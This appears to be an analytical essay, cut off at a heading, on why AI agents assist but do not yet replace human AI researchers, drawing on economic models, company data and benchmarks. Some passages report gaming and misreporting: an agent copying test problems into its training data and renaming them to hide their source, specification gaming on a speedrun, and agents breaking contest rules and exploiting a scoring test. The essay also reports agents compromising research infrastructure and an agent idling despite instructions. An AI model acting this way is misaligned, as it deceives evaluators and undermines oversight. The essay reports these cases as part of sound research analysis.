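# Partial substitution: why AI agents can do AI research work without yet replacing human researchers

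## The puzzle and the economic terms needed to state it

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. It includes choosing ideas, writing code, and training and testing models. AI agents now do a growing part of this work. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. Agents write code, launch experiments and sometimes find improvements that people had missed, yet the companies that build them still rely on human researchers. In economic terms, agents are imperfect substitutes for researchers, which means they can replace some human research effort, but no number of them replaces all of it.

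Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out this odd combination in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (April 2026), observing that AI seems to contribute to AI research on its own but still does not replace people. One of their examples is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google. Google reported that it made a key piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Software is cheap to copy, so if one agent can do a researcher's job unaided, we would normally expect a company to run thousands of them and stop paying researchers.

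The observation still holds after several newer generations of models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a similar result from November. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from the organisation's own work. All six fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its general index of capability. This is only indirect evidence about research inside AI companies, because Epoch's office work differs from that research.

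### What AI research consists of

Whether agents can replace researchers depends on what researchers do. In an earlier Epoch AI study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, participants described their work as a loop of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, reading the result and starting again. They formed hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation, but the loop needs both. So a tool that only implements could save most of a researcher's hours without being able to do the researcher's job.

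Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, gives a finer breakdown of AI research work. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations by their tasks, and economists use it to estimate which jobs a technology will affect. It is far too coarse for AI research. The first task listed under the nearest occupation is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

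Epoch's replacement contains over sixty tasks, grouped into six phases. Researchers *decide* what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. They *design* research ideas and engineering specifications, and *build* code and datasets. They *run* training and evaluation jobs, along with the hardware and the service that answers users. They *analyse* experiments, models, deployments and outside work, and they *communicate* findings, feedback and decisions. Each phase has subdivisions; "run", for instance, includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the public service stable. Epoch splits a task in two wherever AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It makes especially fine divisions among tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree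 about how soon AI will manage them.

A list like this is limited because it is modelled on human work. Agents may not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo for colleagues, and they might make progress in ways that look nothing like the current workflow. Epoch acknowledges this. But the list does show how many different steps go into improving a model. OpenAI describes these steps as a chain. Someone designs an improvement, writes tests to judge it, builds the infrastructure to try it at scale, catches bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merges the winning idea into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

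### Substitutes, complements and the number between them

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as with petrol from two filling stations. They are complements when each is of little use without the other, as with petrol and a car. Most pairs lie somewhere in between, and economists describe a pair's position with a single number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma).

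If a company wants a given amount of research for the least money, and agents become 1% cheaper relative to people, it will raise its ratio of agents to people by about σ percent. Whether σ is above or below 1 determines whether spending on agents then rises or falls relative to spending on people. For example, if the relative price of agents halves and σ = 2, the ratio of agents to people quadruples, so relative spending on agents doubles. If σ = 0.5, the ratio rises by only about 40% and relative spending on agents falls by about 30%, since the company has little use for more agents without more people to go with them. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

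To turn this into a statement about research, write L for human labour and X for agent labour. X is in researcher-equivalents: one unit does as much as one researcher, on tasks that agents can do. Let α (alpha) be the automated share, the fraction of research tasks that agents can perform at all. Research capacity R is the most research that a company can get from given amounts of both. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives this formula for it:

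$$R=\left[\alpha^{1/\sigma}X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

This is called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. Kenneth Arrow and three co-authors used the form in 1961 to study machines and workers. Later works, including *The Future of Work and Capital* (Stiefenhofer, 2025), use human and AI labour as inputs.

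In the formula, agents spread their labour X over the share α of tasks, so each of those tasks gets X/α. People spread their labour L over the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L/(1 − α). R is a kind of average of these two amounts, and σ determines how heavily the average is weighted towards the smaller one.

At one extreme, as σ grows without limit, R becomes the sum L + X, so people and agents are interchangeable at a constant rate. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a model of AI as a form of capital, works through this case, in which each unit of AI displaces the same amount of labour however much AI is already in use. At the other extreme, as σ falls to zero, R becomes the smaller of X/α and L/(1 − α), which economists call fixed proportions. Once agents have covered their own tasks, adding more does not increase R.

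The difference is large in practice. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, agents can do half of all tasks, and its agent labour grows tenfold.

| σ | R with X = 100 | R with X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (interchangeable) | 200 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 200 | 866 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 364 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 200 | 200 |

With σ = 0.5, capacity would stay below 400 even with an unlimited supply of agents. Human labour is then a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits capacity no matter how plentiful the other inputs are.

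In the row for σ = 2, 400 units of agent labour and no people would produce the same 200 as the original mixed team. So the claim that no number of agents can replace all human effort holds only if σ is 1 or below. With a higher but finite σ, the company could do without people but would still choose to keep a few, because the first few researchers add a great deal. We therefore cannot tell whether the true σ is above or below 1 just from the fact that the company employs researchers.

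Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements, with σ between 0 and 1. Even then, total labour can still be the simple sum L + X if agents are able to do many tasks but the company has too little computing power to run many agents. People then do some of the tasks that agents could do, and an extra unit of human labour is worth the same as an extra unit of agent labour. The CES formula applies only while α is below X/(L + X), the agents' share of all labour.

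The standard economic model of how ideas are produced comes close to assuming L + X throughout, because it counts research effort as a single quantity and doesn't distinguish between kinds of researcher. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. This objection is based on intuition rather than measurement, but it seems right to doubt a model in which enough researchers can always make up for a missing skill.

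### Automation and augmentation

AI can save human effort through automation, where the agent does the task, or augmentation, where a person still does it, but faster or better. The gain in that person's output, speed or value of work is called uplift.

The boundary between assisting with a task and automating it is blurry. Epoch AI rates each task in its taxonomy from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, the person has almost no role. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. For example, a researcher who spends the morning correcting an agent's work could reasonably report a 3 or a 4.

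The distinction matters because the two have opposite effects on the demand for people. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models a professor who invests in AI and decides how many research assistants to hire. The investment leaves fewer tasks that need an assistant, but makes each assistant more productive at those tasks. The professor hires fewer assistants if the first effect is stronger, and more if the second is. This result comes from a model, not from hiring data, but it suggests that a growing research staff does not prove that agents cannot do the work.

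*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates automation from *automatability*. Research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point, because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it. So there may be no puzzle, because AI companies may already have AI that could replace their researchers but not yet be using it that way.

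The available evidence suggests that slow adoption is not the whole explanation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results outright. Two papers is a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and stronger models have come out since. Still, no company habits or regulations held the agents back, so they should have done much better if slow adoption were the only obstacle.

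### Two older families of model

Observers disagree about how significant the same developments are. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some who think fully automated AI research is coming and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Formal models of AI research are split in a roughly similar way.

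In the first family, AI speeds up human researchers, typically by taking over some of their tasks. People remain necessary, and better AI makes each of them more effective. In a recent example, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

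The second family starts after people are no longer needed for AI research. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) begins with what they call ASARA, AI that can fully automate AI research. From that point on, agents are the researchers. The cost of computing limits their number, so each improvement that lowers this cost enlarges the research workforce.

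Cunningham and Shetty describe these, broadly, as models of an early and a late stage, and find that neither kind fits the present well. In the early-stage models, AI multiplies what people do, but agents now find some improvements without a person. The late-stage models put agents on a par with people, which makes it hard to explain why anyone still pays human researchers. Both kinds also predict that better AI brings a lasting rise in the *rate* of progress, but Cunningham and Shetty see a burst of gains after each new AI model, which then ends. They trace the mismatch to the way most of these models sum up the state of knowledge in one number, so that a shallow trick and a deep idea count the same if they save the same amount of computing. Their alternative compares agents to robots in an orchard that can pick only the lower apples.

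The case against the late models seems solid as long as companies still need their researchers. The case against the early ones is weaker, because agents in a task-based model can work unaided on the tasks they can do, and Tadepalli was still building on such a model in October 2026. But a task-based model cannot easily represent an agent that takes a small improvement from idea to tested result and then fails to find the next one. The disagreement is about whether to divide research by task or by improvement.

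Dividing research work by task suggests that agents cannot do some tasks at all, and that these tasks hold back the rest of the work. If the work is divided by improvement instead, agents seem able to do the whole job, but only for the easier improvements. Agents may also be able to do nearly all of the work but make mistakes often enough that somebody has to check it.

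## What agents do inside AI companies and where people step in

Only the AI companies can see which research tasks their staff hand to agents and how those tasks turn out. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both published such data in 2026. The data are detailed but hard to interpret, because each company chose what to count and what to release, and several key numbers depend on AI models that grade records of other AI models' work.

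### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday measures running time. OpenAI added up the hours that agents ran across its research organisation, converted them to eight-hour days and compared the total with human labour. The agents' total was smaller than the human total before June 2026 but had overtaken it by mid-August, partly because a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

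The 3.1 figure measures agents' running time rather than their output, so an hour spent on a dead end adds as much as an hour spent fixing a bug, and ten agents trying the same fix count ten times. It is therefore not the ratio of X to L in the CES formula, where agent labour must be in researcher-equivalents. If an agent-workday were worth a fifth of a researcher's day on tasks that agents can do, X would be about 0.6 times L. OpenAI gave no conversion rate in September, and it defines "researcher" broadly, to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

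OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes) using Epoch AI's taxonomy of research tasks. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs for problems. High-level planning was still a very small share of what agents wrote.

That last finding is weaker than it looks, because code takes many tokens and a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence. Even a company that let agents make all its strategic decisions would use few tokens on planning. OpenAI's explicit statement that people set its research priorities is better evidence.

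Some of the most convincing evidence that agents replace people, as opposed to helping them, is that OpenAI's researchers now ask their colleagues for less technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. This evidence comes from what people did and doesn't rely on an AI judge. It covers one narrow service, but a broken experiment can hold up a researcher for a long time.

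OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew over the same period, but the company's computing power also grew significantly, which would allow more experiments even without agents. We therefore can't tell from the count how much the agents contributed.

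### How often agents finish without help

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks that researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by estimates of how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

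The success rates leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose a classifier cannot judge 20 sessions out of 100, and 40 of the other 80 succeeded. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The excluded sessions are probably not a random sample, and may well include more of the open-ended work, because it is much harder to tell whether someone has drawn the right conclusion from a training run than whether a broken script now runs.

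In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents completed tasks with no human intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated time for a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

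A task that an agent finishes after one correction counts as a success in the September data but not in this table. OpenAI also updated its method, so the two sets of numbers do not form a single series.

A doubling in seven months is fast, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, in which case the rise does not measure ability alone. For example, if agents succeeded unaided at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, a team that delegated four routine tasks for every unfamiliar one would see a success rate of 52%. If the team then delegated equal numbers of each, the rate would drop to 40%, even though the agents were no worse.

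The bias could go in either direction. The rate falls when researchers come to trust agents and give them harder work, and rises when they learn what agents are bad at and stop delegating it. OpenAI found in September that its staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, so the first effect seems somewhat more likely to me.

The 46% is a share only of the tasks that people delegate to agents, so the share of all two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could do unaided may be quite different.

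Success also varied widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes reported that, from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Some of this gap may come from differences in length or difficulty. Still, writing serving code is engineering, not strategy, so agents fall short in execution as well as judgement. OpenAI's researchers also complained of bad code and bad analysis from agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quoted the company's own summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

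### Anthropic's code and its catalogue of tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is cautious because Anthropic's system for tracing authorship has gaps. The remaining lines also include code that other software generated automatically, so people typed less than a fifth of the merged code.

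The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, giving a personal view that others at METR dispute, argues that if the rest of a researcher's work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the amount of code only so far. For example, a researcher might spend half the week coding and half on other work, and need both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole week on the other work, which would double both the research and the code. An eightfold rise is well beyond that limit, so engineers must be using code more freely than they used to.

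Favaro and Clark give an example of what the extra code is for. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would otherwise have left this work undone, so the fixes were useful but did not save anyone four years. This is a reason to be careful with any measure that converts agents' output into the human hours needed to reproduce it.

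Staff estimates have a different weakness, because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true uplift to be somewhat lower for this reason. METR (2026) more sharply criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk.

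Anthropic measures success roughly as OpenAI does, with Claude judging whether the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would normally take two to three days.

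This is impressive work, but someone had already noticed the problem and knew it was worth solving, and the fix was easy to check. "Open-ended" here means that the method was open. Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% also aren't comparable, so they don't show that Claude is twice as good. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI groups them by how long they would take a person, and each company uses its own judge. A Claude judge might also share some blind spots with the Claude agent it grades.

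In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposed a broader set of measures, covering how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how companies allocate computing power. For the first, Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. By this measure, Claude leads about a quarter of the work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

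That is far below 80%, but the two figures are compatible because coding is only part of research, and a person can lead a piece of work in which Claude writes all the code. The catalogue can also include tasks that nobody delegates, which success rates leave out.

The measure's weak point is how it weights tasks. For example, a company's staff might spend 100 hours a week on each of two tasks until agents take over one, which then needs only five hours of human supervision a week. AI has automated half of the work if the tasks are weighted by the old hours, but less than 5% if they are weighted by the new ones. Regularly updating the weights could therefore hide a lot of automation, but if they are never updated, they stop reflecting how staff spend their time.

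### Choosing what to do next

Favaro and Clark compare Claude's progress to a career at Anthropic. New employees fix faults that others have specified. With experience, they receive a goal and work out the method. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Claude can now do much of the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic reports large gaps in its choice of goals. People are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

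Anthropic tested a modest form of this judgement using real sessions from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour that set the investigation back, showed Claude models the work up to that moment, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview, the company's best in April 2026, won 64%.

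The models had an advantage here, because Anthropic had picked moments when the person went wrong. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming Mythos Preview's rates were 64% in the first set and about 20% in the second, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers went wrong at more than about two-thirds of such moments, which seems unlikely. Hindsight is also a problem, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had worked out but nobody had tried the model's. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably more informative than either number alone, and it suggests that models are getting better at this kind of judgement.

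A similar division of labour appears outside AI companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject better. These were general users, so the result is little direct evidence about frontier research. But it suggests that expertise makes an agent more useful, as we would expect if the two are complements.

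Delegation has also created new work for people. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as agents produced more code. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Staff also have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue, so choosing between them takes more work.

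METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The assessment drew on internal data and, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), interviews with roughly 15 employees over 11 weeks. According to the website Globaia, METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

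METR has less reason than Anthropic to present the company's models favourably, so its view deserves some weight. But readers cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate of the pace also varies with how one analyses the benchmarks, from 1.1 to 2.9 times according to Lorica.

Of Epoch's six phases, companies have delegated "build" and "run" the most, although serving code is a clear exception. In "analyse", agents are good at tracing a crash to its cause, but people still judge which results to believe. In "design", agents often choose the method once a person has set the goal. There is little direct evidence on "communicate", apart from the technical questions that researchers now put to agents instead of colleagues. "Decide" remains mostly human at both companies.

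People may keep part of "decide" for reasons other than skill. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. A more capable agent would not obviously have been better suited to make those decisions, because the company needed to contain the agents.

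## How agents fare on short, scored tasks and on open research questions

Company data leave out the work that nobody delegates to agents, and outsiders cannot check the grading. Public tests avoid both problems, because the people who run them choose the task, fix the budget and usually release the results. Most use tasks that a program can score, such as training a small model in less time. A few give agents an open research question and ask experts to judge the answer. Agents do far better on the scored tasks, where they sometimes beat the best human result.

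RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues released in 2024, was an early direct comparison between agents and people. Agents and human experts worked on seven research-engineering problems under time limits, and a program scored their solutions. The agents progressed faster at first, but their scores levelled off while the experts kept improving, and the experts scored higher under longer time limits. Cunningham and Shetty built their apple-picking model to explain this pattern. A claim that agents beat experts therefore meant little without the time limit. Those agents are now two years old, so it is more useful to ask whether newer ones still level off, and at what score.

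### Improving systems that people had already tuned

A harder test is to improve something that skilled people have already worked on, since the agent has to find what they missed. Google's AlphaEvolve improved Gemini's training code and the scheduling of Google's computers. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the search continues from the better ones. AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip, by 23%, so Gemini's training as a whole sped up by much less. In January 2026 another system, TTT-Discover, made a kernel from the protein-structure model AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set that task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

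Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried something similar in March 2026 with his autoresearch project. An agent edited the training code of a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes on one H100 (an Nvidia AI chip), and checked the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. Over about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by roughly 11%.

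Most of the successful changes were small adjustments, such as new values for constants. At least one just changed the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. With 700 tries and a noisy score, some changes will look good by luck, and the new seed almost certainly did. But most of the gain seems real, because Karpathy found that the changes added up and improved nanochat, the project the code came from. Karpathy said that it was not groundbreaking research and that the agents were "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

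The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible, provides a longer record of human work to compare with agents' work. By April 2026, contestants had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One of the most important human contributions was Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training), which cut the time by 21%. Contestants credited AI systems with helping on four recent records. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of these. One replaced slow loops with library calls and saved about 1.2%, and the other merged two chip operations and saved about 0.9%.

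This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Muon arrived in October 2024, when training still took half an hour, and the agents' patches came after people had already taken most of the easy gains. The 77 records cut training time by only about 4% each on average, and one human record saved 8% by upgrading a software library. A large gain also doesn't require a deep idea. On AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, one of the largest speed-ups by an agent, 142-fold, came from replacing plain Python with calls to a standard library. The better argument for Muon is that developers have since used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters, while the agents' patches applied techniques that programmers already knew.

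### Agents catch up on the speedrun

Agents improved quickly at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether they could reproduce 19 of the human records, starting each time from the previous record's code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up, even with hints about the method.

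A year later, the AI company Prime Intellect ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on its idle chips for two weeks. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes their work on a track where contestants try to reach a target in the fewest training steps and may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, and Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

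The agents had a lot of human help. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what an agent was doing, but also when one broke the rules or fixated on a single method. In the first session, Claude repeatedly declared the work finished and sat idle for about 22 hours in total, despite instructions to continue. An important part of its record was a method that a human contestant had published, which Claude found only because staff had restarted the session.

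Prime Intellect also tried a session in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. The agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

By August, the claimed human record had moved to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on the same track, this time with no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and had to find everything else themselves. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These are best-case figures, because the company usually started at least three runs per model and extended the most promising one.

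GPT-5.5's result worsened from 2,950 steps in May to 3,234 in August. Its best August run lasted about a day, which explains some of the difference. Still, the decline suggests that much of its May result depended on reading other people's methods. Fable 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 without them, although it may have learned published techniques in training.

Fable 5 also didn't level off the way RE-Bench's agents had. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the rest of the run, so its progress slowed a great deal but continued for more than a week. But the comparison with people is different here, because the human record is the work of a whole community rather than one expert with a time limit.

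None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the models differed mainly in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one unlucky run, or mistook their own bugs for proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful alone but useful together. The agents therefore showed some of the judgement people call research taste, but no new ideas.

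*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar result from another small contest, in which agents trained an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Fable 5 set the state of the art, but it also gamed the rules.

### Training a model to be useful

Speedruns start from code that already works well, while PostTrainBench gives agents a larger part of the job. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and answers questions. Rank and colleagues gave each agent a small base model and ten hours on a single H100 to raise the model's score on one test. The agent had to find data, choose a training method and write all the code.

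In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make the model Gemma better at writing short Python functions. Claude started training it on about 200,000 examples but ran out of time after almost six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, worked out that a missing file was crashing the evaluation, and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37%, and running Claude cost under $5.

In March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, with an average score of 23.2% across four base models and seven tests. The base models averaged 7.5% before post-training, and their developers' official versions averaged 51.1%. A later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a higher score for the best agent, 27.9%.

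The early gains are less impressive than they look, because base models often give correct answers in the wrong format. They reached 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, and thought going much further would require harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers.

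Newer agents have gone further, at least on one of the base models. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives these scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Post-trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Coding | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Competition maths | 15.0 | 26.7 |
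| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The base model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between it and the official version. In March, the best agent had closed 36% of the gap across all four base models. The two figures cover different sets of models, and scores vary a lot between runs, but the improvement is large.

It is hard to say whether the official versions are a fair standard. Their developers used thousands of hours of chip time, compared with the agents' ten. But an official version has to perform well on many kinds of task, while the agents trained a separate model for each test, so an agent that beats the official version at function calling has not shown that it could produce a model people would want to use.

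Some agents also cheated. Rank and colleagues flagged Opus 4.6, the top scorer, for contaminated training data in 12 of its 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide their source. An AI judge looked for such cases, and any run it flagged received only the base model's score. Prime Intellect had tightened its rules after earlier agents exploited the statistical test for a record. So even when agents need no help with the task, people have already done some of the research by building a score that is hard to cheat.

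### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues used two unpublished papers to test agents on research that has no automatic score. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the people who wrote each paper review the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer because the paper is unpublished, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

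Earlier projects had sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, and a few were accepted. This is weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only those accepted, and reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Both test papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights directly. The other was about building an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm has to work without the correct answers, and it should ignore harmless changes in the data.

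Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question with its own computer, internet access and rented chips. The researchers had planned for five days but added a sixth because the model's drafts listed experiments it would run with more time. Apart from the extension, people only fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and most had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also liked the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They were interested in a minor result showing that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly.

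Even so, the personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. Both agents ran into trouble when their first ideas failed. The agent on the personality question had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches to the alarm, rejected them all within 14 hours, and tried no others in the remaining days. It concluded that the signals inside the model offered no advantage for such an alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

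The experiments were also too weak to justify giving up. Both agents relied heavily on small, artificial or hand-picked data, which the reviewers considered a central flaw. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This suggests that models recognise poor research more easily than they produce good research, but the evidence is weak, because an AI reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

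Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own Codex software in case the original setup was the problem. This agent did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but it too ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It used up its $3,000 model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate or writing the paper.

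### How much two cases can show

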